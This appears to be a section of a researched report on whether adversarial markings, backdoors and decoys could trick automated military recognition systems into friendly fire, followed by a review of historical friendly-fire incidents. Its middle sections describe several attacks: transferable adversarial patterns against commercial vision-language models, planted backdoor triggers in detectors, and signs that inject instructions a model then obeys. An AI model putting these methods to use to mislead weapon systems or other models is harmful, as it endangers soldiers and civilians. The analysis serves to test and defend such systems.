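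Research on self-driving cars gives a similar ranking. In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) studied printed patches placed below traffic lights. They concentrated on relabelling red as green because they reasoned that a car with a stored map can tell when a light has vanished, and that an invented light would be implausible. Their patch made an automated test car continue through a red light, although the effect depended on weather and distance. A weapon looking for moving vehicles has no map of where they should be, so it would presumably be worse than the car at detecting hidden or invented ones.

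In some tests on recorded images, the patches also made lights vanish or created new ones. An attempt to cause a targeted error can thus fail and produce an error that is easier to cause. This would hinder an enemy trying to induce friendly fire, since a pattern that hides the friendly unit carrying it keeps that unit safe from the weapon.

### Patterns that carry over to other models

An enemy without the weapon's model has to compute the pattern on a substitute and rely on transfer, where a pattern made against one model also deceives another. Liu and colleagues measured transfer between their five models using 100 pictures. When they made untargeted patterns against one model, the others labelled only 5 to 39 per cent of the pictures correctly. Targeted patterns hardly transferred, with a second model giving the chosen label for only 0 to 4 per cent of the pictures.

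The map of territories partly explains the difference. Liu and colleagues found that the border around the correct label was in much the same place in all five models, but the territories further out differed. The same push therefore takes a picture out of the correct territory in every model, but into a different wrong one in each. The RAND test counted any wrong label as a success, so the substitute model's success there may not extend to attacks that aim for a particular wrong label.

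Keeping a model secret protects it less well against an attacker who has several substitute models. When Liu and colleagues computed each pattern against four models at once, the fifth model gave the chosen label for 11 to 46 per cent of the pictures. They also submitted pictures to Clarifai, a commercial service whose model, training data and label list they did not know. By their own judgement, 18 per cent of the pictures made against four models came back with labels close to the chosen one, compared with 2 per cent of those made against a single model. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) used related categories as stand-ins to make patterns computed on one model produce a chosen label on another, even when the two models had no labels in common.

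Targeted transfer has improved a great deal since then, and the best recent evidence comes from vision-language models, which take in pictures and answer in words. They have no fixed list of labels, so the attacker picks a second picture and tries to make the model describe the first as if it were the second. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, used open models to compute changes to pictures and in August 2026 tried them on five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and three versions of GPT-5.6. On average, the five models described 66.7 per cent of 1,000 altered pictures as showing the chosen subject, compared with 45.2 per cent for the best earlier method tested. Examples in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) include a panda that three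 commercial models all described as a dog.

The gap between how often attacks cause any error and how often they cause the attacker's chosen error has also narrowed. In *SGHA-Attack* (2026), a basic method deceived the open model LLaVA with 67.7 per cent of pictures but produced the chosen answer with only 27.6 per cent. The full method raised these figures to 99.6 and 96.4 per cent.

These results depend on how success is scored. Jia and colleagues counted a success when another AI model rated the two descriptions at least 0.5 out of 1 for similarity. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) used a threshold of 0.9 in tests on slightly older commercial models, and its own method then succeeded with only about 3 to 15 per cent of pictures. The lower threshold is probably the better guide for a weapon that attacks anything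 labelled "military vehicle", and the higher one for a weapon that must tell one make of troop carrier from another. All of these tests altered image files directly, which an enemy outside the drone cannot do.

### Faults planted in training

An adversarial pattern exploits a weakness that training left by accident, whereas a backdoor is a weakness that an attacker creates. *BadDet+* (2026) describes the basic form, in which the attacker adds a small mark, the trigger, to some of the training pictures and changes their labels to the one the attacker wants. In those pictures the mark predicts the label perfectly, so training adjusts the model's weights until the mark alone is enough to raise that label's score. The model learns as usual from the other pictures, which the attacker leaves unchanged.

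Kwik compares this to a squad whose training programme an enemy has secretly edited so that the soldiers rush to the middle of any room with a red carpet. One day they do so in front of waiting gunmen. Their commander had no warning, because no earlier mission had involved a red carpet.

Ordinary accuracy tests miss backdoors for the same reason. Suppose a model labels 95 per cent of 10,000 test pictures correctly. If none of the pictures contains the trigger, a model with a backdoor can score exactly the same. If ten contain it and the model gets all ten wrong, accuracy falls by at most a tenth of a percentage point, which looks like chance. To find the backdoor, the testers would have to try the right trigger, and the attacker could have chosen almost anything. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) used a mug, and they report that it set off the fault from varying distances and angles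 without reducing the detector's accuracy on clean pictures.

Backdoors can produce all three effects on a detector. *BadDet* (2022), an early study, defined four kinds of backdoor attack: the trigger can create an object, make objects vanish, relabel a nearby object, or relabel everything in the picture. In the relabelling attacks that *ODPure* (2026) describes, the box around the object stays accurate. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) refers to an attack in which one backdoor causes all three effects across a whole scene. An enemy could set off a scene-wide backdoor by placing the trigger anywhere in the camera's view, without having to reach a friendly vehicle.

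Sensors other than cameras can also be fooled. *Mirage* (2026) planted a backdoor in a detector that works from laser scans. When the trigger was present, the detector reported 83 per cent of cyclists and 63 per cent of pedestrians as cars. In most of the remaining cases, it failed to detect the person at all. This was a "clean-label" backdoor, meaning that the altered training examples kept their correct labels, so someone checking the labels would have found nothing wrong.

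A backdoor can enter through outside pictures, hired labellers or a reused base model. A second check may catch wrong labels, but a base model is harder to inspect because the fault is already in its weights, and the developer's own pictures may all be sound. *DETOUR* reports that training a detector takes so much computing that developers commonly outsource it or adapt a model from the internet. Military developers have another reason to reuse a model, because labelled pictures of infantry fighting vehicles are scarcer than those of common subjects such as dogs.

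An attacker who trains a model to give a chosen label when it sees a certain pattern doesn't have to search afterwards for a pattern that works, but the label must be one the model uses. Someone who corrupts a general-purpose base model may not know which categories a weapon's developer will later add, or whether the fault will survive further training. Corrupting the weapon's own training pictures avoids this problem, but an army is likely to guard those pictures most closely.

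## Do these deceptions work outside the laboratory?

Most of the high success rates for adversarial patterns come from tests on digitally altered images. An enemy has to print or paint the pattern, and much of it can be lost before it reaches the recognition model. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, sunlight and shadow change the rest, and a drone's camera may capture the whole marking in only a few pixels from high up.

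Several teams have put printed patterns on vehicles and filmed them from the air to measure how much of the patterns' effect remains outdoors. In all of these tests, the aim was to hide the vehicle. There is much less outdoor evidence that relabelling works, and relabelling is the error that matters most for friendly fire.

### RAND's Jeep

The 2022 RAND study by Zhang and colleagues is a useful baseline because the team followed the same kind of attack from image files to a moving vehicle. In their scenario, one side searches for a valuable enemy vehicle with cameras, radar and intercepted radio, and the enemy tries to hide it.

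They began on a computer, with the small image test in which the model was 73 per cent accurate before any attack. The pictures were only 32 pixels square and showed ten kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and ships. The aim was to find out what each piece of knowledge is worth:

| What the attacker had | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The finished model | 65 |
| The training pictures and the model's design | 63 |
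| The design only | 58 |
| The training pictures only | 57 |
| Neither | 55 |

Complete knowledge of the target model therefore gave an attacker an advantage of only ten points over no knowledge. The team suspected that the picture collection partly explained this small gap. Its pictures are so similar that an attacker who trains a substitute on other pictures from the collection ends up with nearly the same model. An enemy with few pictures of the right military vehicles would probably do worse.

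In an outdoor trial, researchers drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote site with open desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They ran the footage through three detectors, each trained on a different collection of overhead images, and used complete knowledge of all three to design patches meant to prevent detection. Adding the patches digitally to the images cut detection to nearly zero on every detector. Printed patches worked only below roughly 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could not resolve the pattern from higher up.

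Even at 100 feet, the detectors still picked up the Jeep in the team's published examples, but marked it as two separate objects. One detector also often labelled the Jeep a building when it had no patch, probably because the detector was trained on satellite pictures of towns. Any test of whether a patch causes mislabelling would have to subtract such errors before attributing the rest to the patch.

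Zhang and colleagues concluded that hiding attacks pose less risk to the American military than academic research implies. They thought a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to fool a surveillance aircraft, which might watch from 250 kilometres away. They also calculated that a patch that hid a vehicle in 99 per cent of video frames would still leave it visible about once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second, which is often enough to track it. This calculation assumes that errors in each frame are independent, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical and tend to produce the same error.

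None of this settles the question of friendly fire, because the team left decoys and other false positives for later work. Having many frames works against a hiding pattern, which has to work almost all the time, but it can help a relabelling pattern, which may have to work only at the moment the weapon selects a target. Suppose a marking gives a friendly carrier a hostile label in one frame out of a hundred. A weapon that acts on a single frame would select the carrier after about 3.3 seconds on average. A weapon that needs the same label in ten consecutive frames would be much safer, though less safe than multiplying the ten probabilities together would suggest.

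The comparison with a surveillance aircraft is also of little use for judging how well patches would work against small attack drones. In Ukraine's September 2026 trial, the drones had to acquire their target from at least 500 metres, too far for patches like RAND's to work. But a quadcopter searching a treeline from 25 metres up would be close enough for the patches to work throughout its search.

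The RAND team tried to reproduce many published attacks and succeeded with a good number of them. It could not reproduce others, and it suspected that some of the published results were cherry-picked.

### Cars filmed from above

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) recounts that Den Hollander and colleagues explored patches as camouflage against aerial detectors, and that later groups worked on making printed patterns look more like their digital originals. It also covers three cars with printed patterns, filmed from about 40 metres up, the height of a ten-storey building, and from a drone at about 60 metres. The attacker again knew the whole model. The paper cites an earlier publication for the printed-pattern results, so the filming may be some years older than the paper.

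The measure was the detector's "objectness" score, its confidence that a region contains any object. From 40 metres, cars with the better of two layouts kept between 20 and 34 per cent of their normal score. Driving the cars instead of parking them made little difference. From 60 metres the results varied more, from 21 per cent in shade to 75 per cent in one test in full sun.

Even the weakest of these results might be enough to hide a car. If a car normally scores 0.95 and keeps 75 per cent of that, its new score is about 0.71, and a drone that attacks only above 0.8 would spare it. But a pattern that lowers the detector's confidence hinders an enemy who wants friendly fire, because it makes any label, hostile or not, less likely to pass the threshold. Woo and Lee state that they did not try to make the detector name another kind of object.

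Part of the effect seems to come from covering up the car rather than from the computed pattern. In the digital half of the study, the detector scored 56 out of 100 on mean average precision, a standard measure of how well a detector finds and labels objects. With one layout, a random pattern lowered the score to 20, and a computed pattern of the same size lowered it to 6. An army could therefore get much of the benefit from a tarpaulin. The layout that lowered objectness most on the computer was the weaker one after printing, so an attacker who relied on simulation would have chosen the less effective layout.

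*ARMOR* (2026) tested a printed patch on a real car and found it nearly as effective as the digital version. A printed patch might be expected to do worse, since it is coarser and only reflects the light around it, while a digital patch is perfectly sharp and in effect gives off its own light. The paper also tested whether motion blur would spoil the pattern. Driving a real car fast in a small space was too dangerous, so the researchers used three palm-sized replicas with pull-back motors. Despite the blur, the undefended detector's confidence was only 0.11. A toy filmed at close range is a rough stand-in for a troop carrier at 60 kilometres an hour, but the result does not support the idea that speed alone protects the weapon.

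RAND's limit of 30 metres therefore does not apply generally. The range depends on the camera, the size of the marking and the detector. Better cameras help the attacker, because they resolve the pattern from further away. In all these trials, the attacker had access to the model under attack. Until an enemy captures a drone, it has to compute the pattern on a substitute model, and none of the trials tested outdoors whether such a pattern would still hide a vehicle.

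Relabelling has worked on physical objects, such as the printed turtle and the traffic light, but at shorter range and not on a vehicle seen from the air. Relabelling a carrier from a drone would probably be harder than hiding it, because the blurred remains of the pattern would have to push the model towards one particular label. This is an inference rather than a measured result.

### Radar, heat and sound

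RAND's radar experiment was a simulation. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from echoes that a moving aircraft collects along its path. Zhang and colleagues used radar pictures of ten types of military vehicle, set into larger scenes, to train a detector to find each vehicle and name its type. They then added the calculated echo of a small metal reflector to the vehicles. The detector's mean average precision, a score for how well it finds and names the vehicles, fell from 57 to 32. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect, and retraining the detector reversed almost all of the drop.

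The team counted the detector's lost points as hiding, but a detector loses points both when it misses a vehicle and when it finds the vehicle and names the wrong type. The published figure combines the two errors, so it cannot show that the vehicles were hidden. If the list of types included the owner's vehicles as well as the enemy's, some of the lost points could come from friendly vehicles labelled as hostile, but nobody can tell how many from the total.

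They also describe transmitters that can put false information anywhere in a radar picture. Such a transmitter must track the radar accurately, and it would deceive a human analyst as well as the software. They think an enemy who could do this would have no reason to settle for noise that fools only a recognition model. Similarly, they concluded that AI adds little to the weaknesses that radar in general already has.

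The team adds that a printed pattern would not deceive radar and probably would not deceive a heat camera, which records how warm a surface is, not its colour. An enemy would need a different method for each sensor.

The RAND study does contain one targeted error, in sound. The team altered a recording of someone saying "we plan on retreating" so that a transcription program wrote "continue forward", although a listener heard no difference. Such a change could lead an army that relies on automatic transcripts of intercepted radio to misjudge where enemy troops are going. But when the researchers played altered recordings into a microphone and sent them over the radio, background noise ruined the effect. The unaltered recordings also arrived too noisy to transcribe properly, so the transcription software failed as much as the attack did.

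In a related test, in which a program had to recognise who was speaking, simply lowering the quality of the recording caused more errors than a computed alteration did. The program was right 82 per cent of the time with clean recordings, 70 per cent with the computed alteration and 32 per cent with the lower-quality recordings.

### Signs that a model can read

Vision-language models can also read writing in a picture. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, showed that these models may treat a written sign as information about the scene or even as an order. They tested GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, and InternVL2.5, a smaller open one. Stronger models have since overtaken both.

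The drone-tracking experiment comes closest to what an enemy would need to cause friendly fire. In the test scenario, police send a drone to look for a missing patrol car. An ordinary detector picks out every car in view, and a language model then determines whether each one belongs to the Santa Cruz police. In one example, the scene contained an unmarked police cruiser and a black civilian sports car. The model rejected both without interference, but when the sports car carried the name of the police force, the model accepted it as the patrol car.

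This is relabelling in the dangerous direction, because the models mistook another vehicle for the target. On pictures not used to design the sign, the sign worked 91 per cent of the time with GPT-4o and 66.5 per cent with InternVL. Without the sign, GPT-4o never made this error and InternVL made it 15 per cent of the time. But the cars and the street were computer-generated, and the researchers added the writing to the images digitally. The military equivalent would be a drone that is instructed to find an enemy command vehicle and selects a friendly lorry because a sign on it matches the description.

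The researchers assumed that the attacker could query the model beforehand and knew the instructions its owner had given it, but the attack did not require access to the model's internals. The words on the sign mattered more than its appearance. In the tracking task, well-chosen words in plain lettering deceived GPT-4o 87 per cent of the time, while badly chosen words in optimised colours never did. The owner would therefore have to guard the wording of the instructions about as closely as the model itself.

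In another simulation, a drone had to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, one clear and one strewn with debris. Without interference, it always chose the clear roof. When the other roof had a sign stating that it was safe to land there, the drone chose that roof in 92 per cent of flights, despite changing light and viewing angles.

The physical trial used a small wheeled robot in a building. A second robot blocked its way, so the correct decision was to stop, but the second robot carried a printed sign with an instruction to proceed. The researchers photographed the scene in different positions and lighting, with and without the sign, and recorded each model's decision for each picture. GPT-4o chose to go forward 88 per cent of the time with the sign and 4 per cent without it. InternVL did so 54 per cent of the time with the sign and 17 per cent without it. In its written reasoning,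 GPT-4o identified the other robot and the danger of a collision, then took the sign as evidence that the way was safe.

In the physical trial, the model identified the obstacle correctly but made the wrong decision. A weapon with separate, fixed engagement rules might be immune to this error, because no sign could change the rules. It would still be vulnerable to the error in the tracking simulation, where the sign changed the answer that a rule would depend on.

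These attacks have practical limits. Burbano and colleagues note that they do not work on simpler recognition models, which cannot follow written instructions. The camera also has to be close enough to read the sign, so people nearby can probably read it too. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also deceived the driving model they tested, so using another language might keep bystanders who read only English from understanding the sign. A crew would probably still notice strange writing on its own vehicle, whatever the language.

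Only one of the tests in the table relabelled a vehicle seen from the air, and it was a simulation.

| Test | Setting | Error sought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, camera | Physical: Jeep filmed from a drone | Hiding | Effective up to about 30 metres |
| Zhang and colleagues, radar | Simulated | Hiding; the score also counts wrong types | Precision fell from 57 to 32 |
| Woo and Lee | Physical: cars filmed from about 40 and 60 metres | Hiding | Cars kept 20 to 75 per cent of their normal score |
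| *ARMOR* | Physical: one car, and toy replicas for speed | Hiding | Nearly as effective as the digital patch |
| Burbano and colleagues, tracking | Simulated drone pictures | Relabelling | 91 and 66.5 per cent on new pictures |
| Burbano and colleagues, robot | Physical: small ground robot | Wrong decision, correct label | 42 to 93 per cent, depending on model and sign position |

### Decoys and dummies in Ukraine

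Ukraine has weapons on which these deceptions might be tried. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that dozens of Ukrainian military units use an autonomous drone from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) ("Development can no longer be stopped"), an October interview with the company's communications director, includes a description of another drone, the Bumblebee, by soldiers of the Khartiia brigade. They say its software picks a specific target from a stored database, locks on and flies the drone to it, with or without a pilot. The interview's headline also raises the question of whether AI guidance can really be deceived.

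Édouard Maurin, who worked in a command post at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that makes decoys, gave a guarded answer the same month. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes a fake radio call he made in January 2025, in which he pretended to be in a trench that either side might have held and asked for help. Two minutes later, a drone's heat camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person coming out of a bunker to check the trench, and the Ukrainians learned from this that the Russians held it. That call deceived people, and Maurin argues that armies should now aim such tricks at the whole automated chain of sensing and classification. He has a commercial reason to claim more, but he calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result".

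Decoys that imitate a radar echo have a longer record. Russia sends foam and wooden drones along with its armed Shaheds, fitted with a lens that makes them look similar on radar. Maurin cites media reports that such decoys made up half of the swarms. They cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. The decoys work in war, at full range and against real air defences, and their users don't need to know anything about the defender's recognition model. However, they cause defenders to waste missiles rather than fire on their own side.

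Maurin hypothesizes that any one decoy may work the first time the other side meets it, but that a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to label it as a fake. He also hypothesizes that, even in the worst case, the decoy will take up some of the analysts' attention before they reject it.

In November 2026, reports appeared of decoys meant specifically for machine vision. Russian troops were setting up false firing positions with mannequins in occupied territory to distract Ukrainian drones, according to УНН's *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ* (2026). *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) describes the purpose as making the drones spend ammunition on a dummy instead of a real position. The effort shows that Russian commanders think the decoys are worth trying, but it is not evidence that one has deceived a drone.

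A model that classifies a mannequin in a Russian trench as a soldier is relying on its outline, which a Ukrainian soldier shares. The mannequin itself can't cause Ukrainian friendly fire, but it exposes the weakness that friendly fire would depend on.

### What a clean test proves

If an army flies its drone past friendly vehicles 300 times and the drone never selects one as a target, the army can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. If the rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 passes without an error would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. In general, n trials without an error put the rate below roughly 3/n at the same confidence level, so the army would need about 3,000 error-free trials to show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. A single error in 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

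A one per cent limit on errors still allows many attacks on friendly forces when a weapon is in mass use. If a drone fleet passes friendly vehicles 5,000 times in a month, an error rate just under the limit would mean up to 50 attacks on its own side.

The calculation also requires independent trials, and consecutive video frames are not independent, because a detector that handles one frame correctly will probably handle the next one correctly too. Woo and Lee's outdoor results rest on 7,351 frames. At 25 frames a second, that is just under five minutes of film, of three cars at two sites, so there may be only a few dozen independent trials. The same caution applies to a manufacturer that reports millions of correctly labelled frames.

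The larger difficulty is that the limit holds only for conditions like those in the test. Let a be the error rate for friendly vehicles that carry an enemy's marking, b the rate for unmarked ones, and q the share of vehicles that are marked. The overall error rate is then

r = q × a + (1 − q) × b.

In an ordinary test the enemy has marked none of the carriers (q is zero), so the result measures the drone's error rate for unmarked carriers (b), not for marked ones (a). Suppose, with invented figures, that b is 0.1 per cent and a is 60 per cent. The drone would have a 74 per cent chance of passing all 300 trials. If the enemy then raised q by marking ten carriers that use the same crossing, the drone would label about six of them hostile, even though the test was sound and its result correct.

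The army can and should add marked vehicles to the test, but it can only add markings it has thought of. If one in 1,000 possible markings works on this model, a test with 300 random ones would miss it 74 per cent of the time. An enemy with a captured drone can keep trying markings until it finds one that works, and then use only that one.

The same reasoning limits what the army can conclude from a failed attack. RAND's patches stopped working above 30 metres, but that result applies only to those patches, one camera and three detectors. It shows that the attack is harder than it looks on a computer, but a better-funded team might still succeed.

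None of the published trials has the design needed to test for induced friendly fire. Such a test would need a team assigned to make the weapon fail, using real friendly vehicles and the weapon's own camera. The team would count how often the weapon labelled a friendly vehicle hostile with enough confidence to pass the engagement threshold, both with and without the deceptive marking.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has a programme meant to supply such people for military AI in general. DARPA's *SABER* (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) describes a "red team", a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. The team is to develop tools and techniques for this and use them on autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. The wider aim is a testing process that the Pentagon can sustain.

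DARPA justifies its SABER programme by arguing that researchers usually test these attacks in simulation, or outdoors under conditions far more controlled than a battlefield. It states that attacks on military AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", and that the security risks of such systems in the field remain largely unknown. Maurin reports something similar from Pokrovsk, from a soldier's perspective. DARPA's public description of SABER covers the programme's aims but contains no test results, so it does not yet show whether a fielded weapon would resist relabelling.

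## Has an automated weapon been deceived into hitting its own side in war?

No adversarial pattern is publicly known to have caused friendly fire, which fits DARPA's assessment. But an army could have suffered such an attack without announcing it or even noticing it.

Friendly fire can be hard to recognise even when nobody has tried to disguise it. In the 1991 Gulf War, depleted uranium rounds from American tanks hit 21 American armoured vehicles, mostly in darkness, rain or blowing sand. Most of the soldiers inside first believed Iraqi rounds had hit them. A damage assessment team identified the cause from the radioactive trace that depleted uranium rounds leave around the holes they make, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*. A marking that deceived a drone would probably leave less evidence, since the paint might burn with the vehicle.

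In several publicly documented incidents, automated equipment, or people relying on it, mistook friendly forces for a threat. In most of them a person decided to fire, and no published investigation has attributed any of them to enemy deception.

### A jet labelled as a missile

Early on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. (The date in British records is 22 March because it was still 23:48 in Greenwich Mean Time.) Patriot is an air-defence system whose radar and computer detect and classify objects in the sky and guide missiles towards them. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry.

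The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The object was the Tornado, which had begun its descent towards its base. The computer classified objects partly by flight profile, and the Tornado's descent met its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which were broad enough to cover the many such missiles available worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

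The computer also treated the lack of a friendly IFF reply as a sign of a hostile missile. The Tornado's IFF had passed a ground check, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning, so the crew would not have known to follow the procedures for flying without IFF.

The battery's own IFF system could check for the encrypted friendly signal, but it did not have the codes loaded for a simpler, unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributing factor, although a power failure might have stopped the aircraft from sending either signal.

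The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They also lacked a full picture of the airspace, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

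The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working without its normal links to headquarters. The crew launched the missile, so in Scharre's scheme this was a semi-autonomous engagement. None of the contributory factors the board listed was an Iraqi action.

The American investigation emphasized the aircraft's role more. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), officials said that the Tornado's IFF failure caused the Patriot system to misidentify it, and that the Patriot crew fired in line with existing procedures and rules. According to Brookings' analysis, automation and the speed of the response were probably enough on their own to cause the loss. That is hard to reconcile with the British finding that a reply to the encrypted signal would have prevented both the misidentification and the launch.

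A Patriot battery also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in the same war, killing the pilot. The system had misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile and recommended firing. Brookings cites a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, which found that the operator approved the recommendation without independently examining the available information.

The US Army has since changed its rules for using the system. By about 2020, crews could engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of friendly fire. They could engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in either mode, and typically used automatic. But this safeguard works only if the system labels the object correctly. In 2003 it labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 a ballistic missile, so even under the new rules both jets would have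 been classed as targets that crews usually engage automatically.

An enemy trying to cause a similar loss could jam a friendly aircraft's identification reply, but could not have controlled the Tornado's descent or the battery's broad criteria for classifying targets.

### A gun that fired at friendly chaff

On 25 February 1991, an automatic gun on the American frigate USS Jarrett hit the American battleship USS Missouri. Missouri was shelling Iraqi forces near Kuwait, two to three miles from Jarrett. The gun was a Phalanx, a radar-guided rotary cannon for destroying missiles at close range, and Jarrett's crew had set it to engage automatically. Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of thin metal strips that gives a missile's radar a false target. The Phalanx fired a short burst at the chaff, and some of the rounds hit Missouri.

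Missouri's former second-in-command estimated that four rounds struck the ship. All but one bounced off. The other went through thin metal and a guest berth, but nobody was hurt.

Of these friendly-fire incidents, only this one clearly involved an autonomous weapon. The crew had earlier switched the gun to automatic, and it then selected the chaff without further human action.

Accounts differ on when it happened. The Department of Defense says the burst came during a real attack, in which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down an Iraqi Silkworm anti-ship missile. *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* (Parken, 2023) places it that afternoon, after Gloucester had left. In this version, the crew of another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw smoke on the shore and warned that a missile was probably coming. The smoke came from an oil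 well that Iraqi troops had blown up. Missouri launched chaff, which fell between the two American ships, and Jarrett's gun locked on to it.

Parken's version more easily explains why the rounds reached Missouri, since a gun aimed at the chaff would have pointed roughly towards the battleship. But it draws partly on a history blog, and the official account of the damage relies on one officer's memory. In either version, nobody was trying to deceive the Phalanx. If Parken is right, the false alarm began with an explosion the Iraqis set off for another purpose.

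The Department of Defense writes that the Phalanx "malfunctioned" for some reason, but the gun may have been working as designed, since chaff is meant to look like a target on radar. Classifying the incident as equipment failure obscures the fact that a decoy drew automatic fire towards a friendly ship. Missouri had launched the decoy itself, but the gun would presumably have reacted the same way to a similar cloud from an enemy.

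The record of this incident is also patchy. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Jarrett (FFG-33)*, the Navy's own history of the ship, gives the speed and height of the Silkworm missile in that morning's attack but omits the burst that hit Missouri. The Navy had acknowledged the incident in 1991, so secrecy hardly explains the omission. An incident's absence from an official history is therefore weak evidence that it didn't happen.

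### USS Gettysburg

The most thoroughly investigated recent case occurred in the Red Sea early on 22 December 2024, when the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The first missile destroyed one jet after its crew had ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet, whose pilot had switched on the afterburners to outrun it. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

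Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that the two jets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly". According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, those on board mistook the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni group then attacking the ships. Neither article makes clear whether the software or a sailor first misidentified the jets.

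Most of the equipment that could have corrected the mistake was working badly or not at all. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours earlier that night. The ship's IFF had failed repeatedly in the weeks before, and the sailors on watch did not know it had failed again. Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the launches so that a helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. The cruiser's crew also believed all friendly aircraft had landed.

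The captain decided to fire, and the investigators judged that decision wrong given all the information available. They also criticised the slow response that followed. The carrier group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the screen had shown a missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

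The two crews also had little practice together. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the incident with the carrier group, and it took no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen.

The Navy attributed the shootdown to too little joint training, weak cohesion and sailors who did not challenge mistakes, according to its short public summary, which is reproduced in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. The summary doesn't mention faulty equipment, but a Navy officer told reporters when it was released that the IFF problem involved software and affected ships across the surface fleet.

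The Houthis affected the outcome by answering the American strikes with drones and missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. The plan then changed, and some of the returning jets were sent to hunt drones. But neither account of the investigation attributes the IFF or network failures to Houthi interference. The released report is heavily redacted, so the public cannot check every conclusion. On the published evidence, this was an accident in which people relied on automated systems that gave them bad information.

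### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz

Much less is known about the two losses in 2026. On 2 March, the third day of the American war with Iran, three American F-15E jets went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. The U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to a mistake by "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said the cause was under investigation.

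A Kuwaiti pilot, rather than a missile battery on the ground, may have shot down the three US F-15Es. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the incident who said that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible and that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* adds that a single Kuwaiti jet, responding to Iranian drones, may have launched all three missiles. Central Command has not publicly confirmed either account.

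A former American fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the survival of all six aviators suggested heat-seeking missiles with small warheads, fired from behind. The former pilot found the episode perplexing, because anyone who gets no friendly reply should then identify the other aircraft by eye, and an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian jet. It is unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. If a Kuwaiti pilot chose the targets, the attack was not autonomous, even if the missiles steered themselves afterwards. None of these accounts offers evidence that Iran deceived the Kuwaitis.

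The F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 is even harder to classify. Central Command's preliminary assessment is that the pilot ejected because of "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). Its statement does not identify the other aircraft or explain what that aircraft's crew or sensors had detected. An American official told Toropin that American forces had fired on the F-16, but it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet directly (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*).

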